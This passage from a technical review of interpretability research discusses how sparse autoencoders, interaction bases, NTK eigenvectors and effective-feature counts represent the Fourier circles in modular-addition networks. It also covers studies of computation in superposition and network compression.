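A short calculation shows what the L1 penalty favours in this situation. Suppose that an embedding for p = 113 consists of five circles of radius r in perpendicular planes, that all residues are equally common, and that the latents' directions have length 1. Suppose also that λ is small enough for the dictionary to reconstruct the embedding almost exactly, so that only the penalty matters. The figures below come from this calculation, not from trained autoencoders.

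A dictionary that follows the Fourier description needs four latents per circle, or 20 for all five circles. Activations cannot be negative, so each circle needs separate latents for plus cosine, minus cosine, plus sine and minus sine. On almost every input, two latents are active on each circle, ten in total. Their activations on one circle add up to r(|cos| + |sin|), which averages 4r/π, or 1.27r. The average total across the five circles is 6.37r.

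Alternatively, the dictionary can have one latent for each residue, pointing along that residue's embedding vector. This takes 113 latents, but only one is active at a time. Its activation equals the vector's length, √5 · r, or about 2.24r.

A single ReLU layer can compute this lookup table. An encoder bias can supply the threshold that picked out residue 17 in the probing example, and the same threshold works for every residue.

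No dictionary can have a lower penalty. A sum of directions of length 1 with non-negative weights is never longer than the total of the weights, so exact reconstruction costs at least the length of x. The lookup table reaches that minimum. Adding more latents to each circle makes the Fourier description cheaper but doesn't close the gap. With s evenly spaced directions on a circle, each point is a combination of its two nearest directions, and the average cost is

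r · tan(π/s) / (π/s)

This falls towards r as s grows, so five circles always cost at least 5r.

| Dictionary | Latents | Active at once | L1 penalty (divided by λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus and minus cosine and sine | 20 | 10 | 6.37r |
| Eight directions on each circle | 40 | 10 | 5.27r |
| A direction for every position on each circle | 565 | 5 | 5r |
| One direction for each residue | 113 | 1 | 2.24r |

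The gap in sparsity penalty grows with the number of circles active together. With K circles of radius r, the lookup table has a penalty of √K · r, while a dictionary with separate latents for each circle has a penalty of at least K · r. For a single circle, the two bounds are equal. The embedding of Manir and Rupa's transformer is concentrated on frequencies 16, 29, 32 and 34. If all four circles had radius r, the penalty would be 2r for the lookup table and 5.09r for a dictionary with four latents per circle.

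The lookup table needs a dictionary with at least one latent per residue, which is easy to provide. The embedding of the p = 113 transformer has 128 dimensions, so a dictionary with one latent per dimension would already be large enough, and one 16 times as large would have 2,048 latents.

When a dictionary instead limits the number of active latents to k, the features it finds can depend on the researcher's choice of k. With k = 1, only the lookup table reconstructs the embedding exactly. With k = 10, the 20 Fourier latents also do so, and the two solutions have equal loss.

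Each latent in the lookup table would look ideal on its own, with a label such as "the input is 17" and no activity on any other input. Together, the latents would describe the embedding as 113 residues packed into ten dimensions, and no single latent would indicate a rotation. The choice of dictionary would also affect methods that count a network's features from the entropy of its latents' activity.

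### Latents spread around a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, trained sparse autoencoders on artificial circles modelled on those in modular addition networks. They first used points spread uniformly around one circle in a plane. An autoencoder with only two latents had to use both on every point, and it used the decoder's constant vector to centre the reconstructed circle. With ten latents, the constant was close to zero, the latents' directions spread out around the circle, and only some latents were active on each point.

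Engels and colleagues note that there is then no natural choice of directions. All ten could be rotated by the same angle and still describe the circle equally well, so their exact positions are arbitrary.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes the same behaviour with 4, 8 and 24 latents. It calls this tiling, because each latent covers one arc of the circle, and reports that more and sparser latents reduce the total loss slightly. This is consistent with the formula for evenly spaced directions, which gives an average penalty of 1.27r for 4 latents, 1.05r for 8 and 1.01r for 24. The savings soon become very small, but a larger dictionary will still keep dividing the circle into shorter arcs, so the number of latents is a poor guide to the number of concepts.

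*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also reports tiling in curved representations other than artificial circles. Each latent responds to a limited region, as some neurons in the brain respond to a limited range of angles. The shape of the regions depends on the type of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders tend to separate points by angle, whereas those with an L1 penalty separate them with straight cuts. The paper concludes that only the whole group of latents represents the geometry, and that a single latent covers only a small part of the concept.

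Engels and colleagues therefore looked for groups of latents. They generated points in ten dimensions, half on a circle in one plane and half on a circle in a perpendicular plane, and trained an autoencoder with 64 latents. Nearly every latent that remained in use lay in one plane or the other. Clustering the latents by the angles between their directions sorted them correctly into two groups. They then reconstructed the data from one group at a time and recovered the original circles almost exactly.

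The method also worked on language models. In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 latents from one layer into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of the clusters. They found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, they inspected roughly 2,000 clusters and found the circles for days and months again, but no other feature that clearly needed more than one dimension.

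In modular addition, each residue has a position on all five circles, whereas each artificial point lay on only one. The calculation above suggests that a dictionary would therefore combine the circles instead of separating them, and that clustering the latents could not undo this. Every direction in the lookup table has components of equal size in all five planes, so no grouping of the latents matches the planes.

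The clustering procedure that Engels and colleagues used for Mistral connects each latent to the two with the most similar directions, then drops connections with a cosine similarity below 0.5. In the lookup table for the p = 113 transformer's key frequencies, if the five circles have equal radii, the procedure would connect each residue's latent to the latents for the residues 16 above and 16 below, at a similarity of 0.52. Because 113 is prime, steps of 16 reach every residue, so all 113 latents would form a single cluster. This cluster would span the right ten dimensions but leave the five circles mixed. A Fourier transform over the residues would separate the circles, but only because the researcher already knows to put the residues in numerical order.

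Under the definition that Engels and colleagues use, a single cluster may even be the correct answer. They call a feature reducible if some choice of axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that are not active together. The five circles are not independent, because one residue determines all five positions. No other split of the ten dimensions gives independent parts either. Two independent parts with i and j possible values would produce i · j combinations, which would have to equal the 113 residues, and 113 is prime. The circles are also always active together. The definition therefore treats the embedding as one ten-dimensional feature, although Nanda and colleagues could remove the key frequencies from the logits one at a time. For these circles, defining concepts by statistical independence gives a different result from defining them by their separate roles in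 the computation.

### A dictionary trained on the adding network

Nobody seems to have published a test of an ordinary sparse autoencoder on a grokked modular-addition transformer. The closest experiment, in *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), uses crosscoders. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads activations from several layers and reconstructs them all from one shared set of latents.

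The experiment measures how much of each neuron's input comes from a single latent. A latent's contribution to a neuron is its activation multiplied by the neuron's input weight along the latent's direction. On each input, the neuron's dominant latent is the one whose contribution has the largest absolute value. Its share is that value divided by the sum of the absolute values of all contributions. If the dominant latent's share were 100 per cent for every neuron, each neuron would respond to one latent at a time, and the latents would not interact inside the MLP.

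In a small language model trained on children's stories (TinyStories), the average share was about 30 per cent. Adding a penalty on all contributions except the largest raised it to 60 per cent with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. A stronger penalty raised it to 92 per cent, with reconstruction loss only 25 per cent higher than without the penalty.

This was not possible in the modular-addition transformer, where the reconstruction loss rose sharply once the share went beyond 60 per cent. *Interactions between crosscoder features* attributes the failure to the circles, because each neuron reads at least a cosine and a sine, and the network needs both. If one latent carries the cosine and another the sine, both contribute on nearly every input. The larger contribution then has a calculated average share of 72 per cent at a phase of 45 degrees, and 78 per cent averaged over all phases.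 The share is lower if separate latents carry the waves in a and the waves in b, since the neuron then receives four contributions. As before, choosing different axes for the circle would only change which neurons mix the two waves.

This is good evidence that a neuron with a single frequency can still combine several dictionary features. But the explanation assumes that the crosscoder's latents are sines and cosines. If one latent fired for each residue instead, a neuron would receive one contribution from a and one from b, and the share would have a different maximum. A list of which residues activate each latent would show which is the case. The experiment also trains the crosscoder under a penalty that works against circular representations, so it shows how the reconstruction fails under that penalty, not which features a dictionary would learn without it.

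### A basis that follows the computation

Sparse dictionaries can have more features than dimensions, but representing the waves used in modular addition doesn't require this. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tests a method that uses no more features than dimensions. The method looks for new axes along which a layer's features affect as few of the next layer's features as possible.

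The method starts with a principal component analysis of each layer. It drops directions in which the activations hardly vary and rescales the others to equal variance. It then measures, across the whole dataset, how strongly a small change along each direction would change the next layer, and rotates the axes to align with the strongest effects. It also drops directions that have no effect on the next layer, even if the activations vary a lot along them. The procedure runs backwards from the output, so it counts only effects on parts of the next layer that later layers use.

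Bushnaq and colleagues applied the local interaction basis to five transformers trained on addition modulo 113 from different random starting points. It was clearly better than principal components at discarding irrelevant directions. After attention, they counted about 14 irrelevant directions among the principal components across the five networks, compared with three in the new basis. Just before the final matrix, the principal components included many irrelevant directions and the new basis included none.

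It was not clearly better at isolating frequencies. For each network, Bushnaq and colleagues took the ten most important directions at each of three layers and counted how many had over 90 per cent of their variance in a single Fourier wave:

| Network | Local interaction basis | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 13 | 5 |

With either method, roughly half of the 30 directions per network met the threshold. The new basis had more single-wave directions in total only because of the last network. Without that network, it had 61 and the principal components had 63. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect every direction near the output to have a single frequency, so some of the mixtures may be harmless.

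The results for connections between features were similarly mixed. Across the attention layer, the new basis needed fewer connections to keep accuracy above 99.9 per cent in all five networks, but across the MLP it did so in only three. An algorithm that sorted the features into modules mostly separated the frequencies in one network but didn't do so reliably in the others. Bushnaq and colleagues selected that network as the clearest example and tuned the algorithm's settings for it.

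Some of the mixing may occur because the circles have nearly equal strength, as may also be the case in Rangamani's decomposition of a recurrent network. If such a method fails to find single-frequency directions, that is therefore weak evidence that the network mixes frequencies.

### Features from the training gradients

Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, ignored the activations and looked at gradients. For a chosen output f, the empirical neural tangent kernel assigns a number to every pair of inputs:

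K(x₁, x₂) = Σ (∂f(x₁)/∂W_i) · (∂f(x₂)/∂W_i)

The sum runs over all the weights W_i of the trained network. A large value means that a small training step on one input would also change the output on the other. Each eigenvector of the table of these values assigns one number to every input, as a wave does. Lin conjectures that the leading eigenvectors correspond to the features the network has learned.

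Lin tested this on an MLP with quadratic activation that adds modulo 29, using all 14 frequencies. The eigenvalues formed two distinct blocks of 56, as expected if each block contains a cosine and a sine at every frequency for two families of waves. Lin then measured how much each block overlapped with each family of 28 waves, where 28 means complete overlap. The leading block scored 27.5 for the waves in a and also contained the waves in b. The other block scored 26.5 for the waves in a + b and also contained those in a − b. Random vectors scored about 1.8.

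A one-layer transformer with p = 29 used only frequencies 1 and 12, which give four waves (two cosines and two sines). Lin computed a separate kernel for the weights of each part of the network. For the attention and MLP weights, the five leading eigenvectors had an overlap of about 3.9 out of 4 with the waves in the inputs. For the final matrix, the overlap with the waves in a + b was 3.97. Lin suggests that the extra dimension, beyond the four needed for the waves, is the constant.

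The kernel recovered the right families of waves without a sparsity penalty. But it recovered only the space each family spans, and individual eigenvectors can mix frequencies within that space, so a researcher still has to know the Fourier waves to recognize them.

Part of the agreement also doesn't come from training, since the leading block in the MLP already matched the waves in a and b before training. The gradient with respect to the input weights is nonzero only for the two residues present in the input, so two pairs affect each other through these weights only if they share a or share b. This pattern is nearly unchanged when all residues shift by the same amount, and Fourier waves are the eigenvectors of any pattern with that symmetry. The block for a + b and a − b is better evidence of learning, because its overlap with the waves in a + b was small at the start and grew fastest around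 when the network began to generalize.

Lin points out that these results are correlations, since no intervention tested whether changing an eigenvector changes the network's behaviour. The results also cannot settle the question of superposition, because an eigenvector is a list of values over the inputs and, like an ablation of the logits, cannot show whether the circles overlap inside the network.

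### Random baselines

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well, with latents that are easy to describe, and still miss the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues showed this on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them, so the data fits the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders. They trained four types of autoencoder with the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

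When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK then recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

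Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared unrestricted dictionaries with restricted ones. In the mildest restriction, each latent's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. These dictionaries explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for unrestricted ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on a test of how well a written description predicts when a latent fires, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing one fact about a subject while leaving others unchanged.

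A dictionary can still learn a good deal under this restriction, because a cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn towards it until their cosine similarity is 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the explained variance fell to 58 per cent and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. Even so, directions that training never adjusted can achieve respectable scores. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgement against sparse autoencoders.

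Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead of the dictionary. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. In many settings, the dictionaries from the random copies reconstructed activations about as well, and their latents were about as easy to describe. Only a control that gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred scored near chance. A random transformer still gives each word a consistent vector, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe.

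Some differences between trained and random networks survive these controls. Heap and colleagues found that the latents of trained models responded to a wider range of words in deeper layers, while those of random models mostly still responded to one or a few words. The gap in description scores was also wider for their smallest models. They cite earlier work in which such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and in which dictionaries found much more structure in a trained chess-playing transformer than in one with random weights. In the artificial data of Engels and colleagues, the latents lined up with two particular planes in a ten-dimensional space, which random directions would almost never do.

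The same control is easy to apply to modular addition. Before training, the 113 residues have random vectors in 128 dimensions, and a lookup table with one latent per residue describes these vectors as sparsely as any dictionary can. Its latents would carry the same labels as those from the trained network, including "the input is 17". Only the arrangement of their directions would differ. The directions would span 113 dimensions in the untrained network, but ten in a trained network with five circles. The angle between two directions would be unrelated to their residues in the untrained network, and would depend only on the difference between the residues in the trained one.

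## Compressing networks that run algorithms

Most of the adding networks described so far had more dimensions than their circles needed, so they had little need to pack features together. A network with too few dimensions for its features is a better test of superposition. It can drop features, let their directions overlap, or encode the same information in another way. Researchers have run this kind of test on networks that sort and reverse short lists. Others have worked out how many functions a narrow layer can compute in principle.

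### Effective features

To tell when a squeezed network starts packing, we need to count its features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, do this with a sparse autoencoder. They train it on a layer's activations, run it on many inputs and add up the activation of each latent. Latent i then has the share

p_i = (total activation of latent i) / (total activation of all latents)

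The number of *effective features* is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − ...)

If four latents have equal shares of the activation, F is 4. If one has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, F is 2.6. Bereska and colleagues divide F by N, the number of neurons in the layer, and call a ratio above 1 superposition, because the layer then carries more effective features than it has neurons.

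The formula uses the latents' activations but not their directions. If F exceeds N, more than N latents are in use and their directions must be linearly dependent, but this can happen without packing. For example, two neurons can store one circle, with the cosine on one and the sine on the other. A dictionary with separate latents for the positive and negative halves of each wave has F = 4 and an F/N ratio of 2, even though the two waves are stored in perpendicular directions. Latents can also overlap when the ratio is below 1.

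To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 of the toy models introduced by Elhage and colleagues, each representing 20 features in five neurons. They calculated a reference value from each model's weights and found a correlation of 0.94 with the value from an autoencoder. The measure therefore ranks the toy models well, but its counts could still be wrong. The toy features also suit an autoencoder much better than circles do, so the test is weak evidence of how well the measure works on networks that add.

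The count also depends on the autoencoder's settings. Bereska and colleagues varied these on a network with 64 hidden neurons that learned three parity tasks. In each task, the network decides whether four particular bits contain an odd number of ones. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or 1, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, F kept growing because the autoencoder split features into finer pieces. With a penalty of 10, most features disappeared. They therefore recommend comparing only networks measured with the same settings.

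Doubling every activation quadruples the reconstruction loss but only doubles the L1 penalty, so a fixed penalty coefficient suppresses more features in a network with small activations.

### Sorting and reversing with too little room

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. Each variable in the program gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of every other variable. A compiled model therefore starts without superposition, and its full list of features is known.

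Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream with a single matrix W. The compressed model applies W whenever a layer writes to the stream and the transpose of W whenever a layer reads from it. They trained only W, using a loss that gave equal weight to matching the original model's output and matching its activations at every layer.

The first program that Lindner and colleagues compress computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The compiled model has 14 dimensions, but six were enough to keep its performance. In a version with eight dimensions, the variables the program needs mostly kept their own dimensions, while the indicators for the irrelevant letters a, b and c disappeared. The indicators for token position overlapped in direction, which Lindner and colleagues consider consistent with superposition because only one of them is on at a time. But overlap alone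 is not superposition, and good performance shows only that the network can use the information this program needs, not that a decoder could recover every feature.

The other program sorts a list of distinct numbers, and compression changed its encoding. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled model. The compiled model stores each number's target position as a set of on/off indicators, one for each position. The compressed model appears to store it as a single number along one dimension, replacing several presence-coding features with one value-coding feature, much as an adding network replaces "the input is 17" with a point on a circle.

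Bereska and colleagues repeated the experiment with programs for reversal and sorting, on lists of up to five symbols from an alphabet of five. They also trained transformers on the same tasks from scratch. In both the compiled and the trained models, the number of effective features settled at 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. The compiled reversal model has 45 dimensions, so the ratio of effective features to dimensions starts at about 0.3. As they narrowed the model, the ratio rose towards 1 but never passed it. With further narrowing, the number of effective features fell along with the width, and performance first declined and then collapsed.

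The two compression schemes differ in ways that affect what these results mean:

| | Lindner and colleagues | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | W to write, its transpose to read | ReLU(WᵀWx) |
| Weight on matching the output, relative to matching the layers | 1 to 1 | 1 to 100 |
| Sign of packing | Overlapping directions | F/N above 1 |

Bereska and colleagues added the ReLU to make packing easier, since it can remove negative interference as in the toy model. This makes the failure to pack more informative. But their formula has no bias, so the formula cannot remove small positive interference. At most 2N directions in N dimensions can avoid positive overlaps with one another, so the scheme can pack at most two features per dimension without error, even if only one feature is on at a time.

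The heavy weight on matching the layers also discourages a compressed model from re-encoding its variables the way Lindner and colleagues' sorting model did. A model free to choose its own encoding might have needed fewer dimensions. But this restriction doesn't explain the counts, because the transformers trained from scratch also settled at 12 and 10.

Bereska and colleagues suggest that the features in these tasks are hard to pack into shared dimensions because they are not sparse. One reason is the small alphabet. If five symbols are equally common, each appears at one position in five on average, and its indicator has a kurtosis of 3.25, barely above the threshold of 3 at which features can start to share dimensions. With 50 symbols, the kurtosis would be about 48. Repeating the experiment with a larger alphabet would help show whether features in sorting and reversal are hard to pack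 in general or only with so few symbols.

The measure can be far above 1 in other networks. For one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, whose output has 512 dimensions, Bereska and colleagues report 5,600 effective features in one part of their paper and 10,000 in another. They used a much larger dictionary for this layer than for the sorting network, so the comparison between the two is only rough.

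### The fall at grokking

Bereska and colleagues also tracked F through a grokking run, in which an MLP with 48 hidden neurons learned addition modulo 53 from 40 per cent of the pairs. F fell sharply when the network began to generalize. They interpret the fall as a change from many superposed features, which stored individual answers, to a compact representation of the rule.

They compared F with the *local learning coefficient*, which measures how tightly the loss constrains a network's weights. The weight settings near the trained one whose loss is higher by at most a small amount ε form a region. As ε shrinks, the region's volume falls roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the coefficient. If the loss is x² + y² for two weights x and y, the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is x² and y has no effect, the area is proportional to √ε,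 so λ is 1/2. A low coefficient therefore means that many changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and researchers use it as a measure of how simple a network is.

The coefficient rose early in training and then fell smoothly, while F dropped abruptly. Their correlation was 0.908. This is weak evidence that they measure the same thing, because it comes from a single random seed, successive checkpoints of one run are not independent, and any two quantities that decline during training will be correlated.

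A more basic problem with F is that the same activations can count as superposition with one dictionary and not with another. Suppose that a layer contains only the circles for the sum a + b, with five frequencies of equal strength, and that all pairs modulo 53 are equally common. A dictionary with one latent per answer has 53 equal shares, so F = 53. A dictionary with four latents per circle has 20 nearly equal shares, so F is about 20. With 48 neurons, the ratio is 1.10 for the first dictionary and 0.42 for the second, so only the first indicates superposition. These values are calculated, not measured, and a real hidden layer also carries waves in a and b separately.

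The L1 penalty favours the dictionary with one latent per answer when the reconstruction is nearly exact, as calculated for the embedding. A sudden fall in F could mean that the network changed, that the autoencoder began to divide the activations differently, or that the activations shrank relative to a fixed penalty. Measuring the rank of the activations and the number of strong frequencies at the same checkpoints would help separate these explanations, since neither measurement needs a dictionary.

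### More functions than neurons

Researchers have not shown that networks trained on sorting, reversal or addition pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, but some tasks allow this in theory. The clearest case is a task where a layer has to compute more new features than it has neurons.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that receives m on/off inputs and has to compute the AND of every pair. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, with output ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 inputs, this takes 499,500 neurons.

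Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and gives it a bias of −1. A neuron then fires only if at least two of its inputs are on. To read the AND of inputs 1 and 2, we average all neurons that are connected to both. Suppose that there are 4,000 neurons and that each is connected to a random fifth of the 1,000 inputs. About 160 neurons are then connected to both 1 and 2, and the average behaves as follows:

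| Inputs that are on | Neurons that fire, out of 160 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 160 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | about 32 | 0.2 |
| 3 and 4 | about 6 | 0.04 |

A threshold of one half separates the correct pair from the others. If at most two inputs are on at a time, the chance of misreading even one of the 499,500 pairs is below 1 in 100,000, by a standard bound on random sampling. The construction needs 125 times fewer neurons than the obvious solution, and each neuron helps compute the AND of thousands of pairs.

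The inputs must be sparse. If input 1 and three inputs other than 2 are on, the average for the pair (1, 2) rises to about 0.6 and the threshold fails. Connecting each neuron to fewer inputs would reduce this interference but also leave fewer neurons to average for each pair.

Hänni and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of active inputs and a fixed error, the required width grows only as a power of log m, where m is the total number of inputs. If the inputs share directions, the width grows roughly as √m (the abstract gives a weaker rate, m^(2/3)). These results describe very large m. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million inputs, the factor log⁸ m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰.

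Errors can also build up when one such layer feeds the next. Hänni and colleagues insert layers between them to reduce these errors, and argue that a network of width d can then imitate sparse logical circuits of width about d^1.5. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for these deep circuits is only a proof sketch.

### How far computation can be packed

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved limits on this kind of sharing. They count how many different tasks a network must be able to perform. Suppose an architecture must be able to rearrange 1,000 features in any order, depending on its weights. There are 1000! possible orders, and each needs its own setting of the weights. The weights must therefore hold at least log₂(1000!) bits, or about 8,530. An n × n matrix of 4-bit weights can hold that many only if n is at least 47.

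In general, computing m′ features takes about m′ log m′ bits of weights. If the depth of the network and the precision of each weight are fixed, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. They can store many more, since the number of rarely active features that fit can grow exponentially with n. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that exactly computes any chosen list of m′ pairwise ANDs when only a fixed number of inputs is on at a time. It uses about √m′ · log m′ neurons, which is close to the lower limit.

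Shi and colleagues stress that the lower limit applies to an architecture that must be able to learn every task in a family. A single fixed task can need fewer neurons. This is why Hänni and colleagues' construction, which always computes the same complete list of ANDs, can be narrower than the limit seems to allow. The limit also does not apply to a network that only has to add modulo 113.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. A successful probe for ANDs wouldn't show that training finds them either, because such probes also work on random layers.

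### The dispute over compressed computation

In 2025, Braun and colleagues described a small network that seemed to show that training does find packed computation. The network has 50 hidden neurons and receives 100 features, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1. It has to output ReLU(x) for every feature x. After training, its average squared error per active feature was lower than 1/12 (0.083), the error of a network that devotes one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the rest.

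Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the design. The network stores the 100 features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection copies them to the output. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, each copied feature picks up a little of the others. Bhagat and colleagues show that training this network is equivalent to training a plain layer of 50 neurons on the target

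ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains the unintended mixing between features. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared for sparse inputs. A network trained with mixing also lost its advantage immediately when they continued training without it. As they increased the mixing from zero, the loss first fell further below 0.083 and later rose again. They could not fully explain how the network exploits the mixing, but an advantage that depends on M is poor evidence that 50 neurons compute 100 ReLUs.

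Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection. The network again handled only half of the 100 features when they trained it on squared error. After they changed the loss to the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 about equally well.

The power to which the loss raises errors affects whether a network neglects some features or spreads the error across them. Suppose a network can either get one feature right and another wrong by 1, or get both wrong by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so squared error favours neglecting one feature. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, which favours spreading the error across both. Every power above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, starting at 2.5, produced evenly spread errors.

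The network represents each feature with a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features. When a feature is positive, it activates the neurons in its code. The output weights then approximately invert the input weights to recover the feature. This causes some interference with other features that share those neurons, and the network reduces the resulting error by making all its outputs somewhat too small.

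Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this account by placing the activations that one feature produces on the neurons of another feature's code. For every pair of features with codes of equal length, the strongest output switched to the other feature. They also rebuilt the network from its codes and only three numbers: one input weight for neurons in a code, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, whereas the loss from handling only half of the features was about 28 times as high. Codes they designed themselves worked about as well, so the particular codes matter little as long as they overlap evenly.

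This is much stronger evidence of packed computation than a low loss alone, because it identifies the mechanism and predicts what happens when the mechanism changes. It comes from one small task with an unusual loss, but Shi and colleagues report that neurons were also shared in two-layer networks trained on pairwise ANDs and in a network that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values.

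*Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a toy model for the all-pairs AND task, argues that earlier toy models had hidden layers smaller than their inputs and did largely trivial computation. This makes it hard to tell whether they compute in superposition or use few neurons for some other reason.

### The same frequencies in a smaller network

In modular addition, the way a network trains can affect how far we can compress it afterwards. *Grokking vs. Learning* compares networks with one hidden layer, trained on addition modulo 113, that differed only in the size of their random starting weights. Those with large starting weights grokked, while the others learned steadily. Both groups learned Fourier waves, and their neurons were about equally concentrated on single frequencies.

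The researchers measured how efficiently the networks encoded these waves by setting the smallest weights in each layer to zero and tracking accuracy as they removed more. They defined compressibility as 1/(1 − A), where A is the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction of weights removed. If accuracy stayed perfect until 80 per cent of the weights were gone and then fell to zero, A would be 0.8 and compressibility would be 5.

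Among the networks that learned steadily, smaller starting weights made the network more compressible but raised the training loss. The grokked networks showed no such trend. In one setting with stronger weight decay, the researchers could remove 95 per cent of the weights with a 5 per cent drop in accuracy, about five times the best compression they achieved with grokking. This advantage disappeared when they increased the batch size from 64 to 200, so it is not a general property of steady learning.

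Pruning removes connections, not dimensions, so a highly compressible network doesn't necessarily store its features in superposition. But in the most compressible networks, the neurons' concentration on single waves fell by almost a factor of ten. The researchers interpret this as the Fourier representation breaking down, and propose checking whether highly compressible networks use more superposition.

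Compressibility also showed no relationship with the local learning coefficient, even though F and the coefficient moved together in the run of Bereska and colleagues. The first comparison is across finished networks, and the second is across checkpoints of a single network. Still, "simpler" weights, fewer effective features and a smaller pruned network are evidently not interchangeable measures.

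### When a network packs

For a network to share neurons among features, the task must need more features than the layer has room for, and the loss must penalize leaving any of them out. It is not enough for the features to be rarely active. In the 100-ReLU task, each feature is active on 2 per cent of inputs and has a kurtosis of 90 whichever loss the network trains on, but the network shares its neurons only when the loss heavily penalizes neglecting a feature.

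A network that re-encodes its features may not need to pack them. The compressed sorting model saved dimensions by replacing a set of indicators with one number. A network that does addition can save dimensions similarly by representing the residues on a few circles instead of separately, and then it doesn't need to pack the waves.

Unlike the waves, the 113 answers meet the conditions for packing, because only one is correct for each input pair and a network that left one out would have a large loss on one in every 113 pairs.

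A network that learns many operations might be under the same pressure to pack its waves into fewer dimensions if its residual stream is narrow. Ten operations that need three circles each would take up 60 dimensions if every circle had its own two, which is too many for a 32-dimensional stream. But the network could still avoid packing by writing the answers to all ten operations onto the same three circles.
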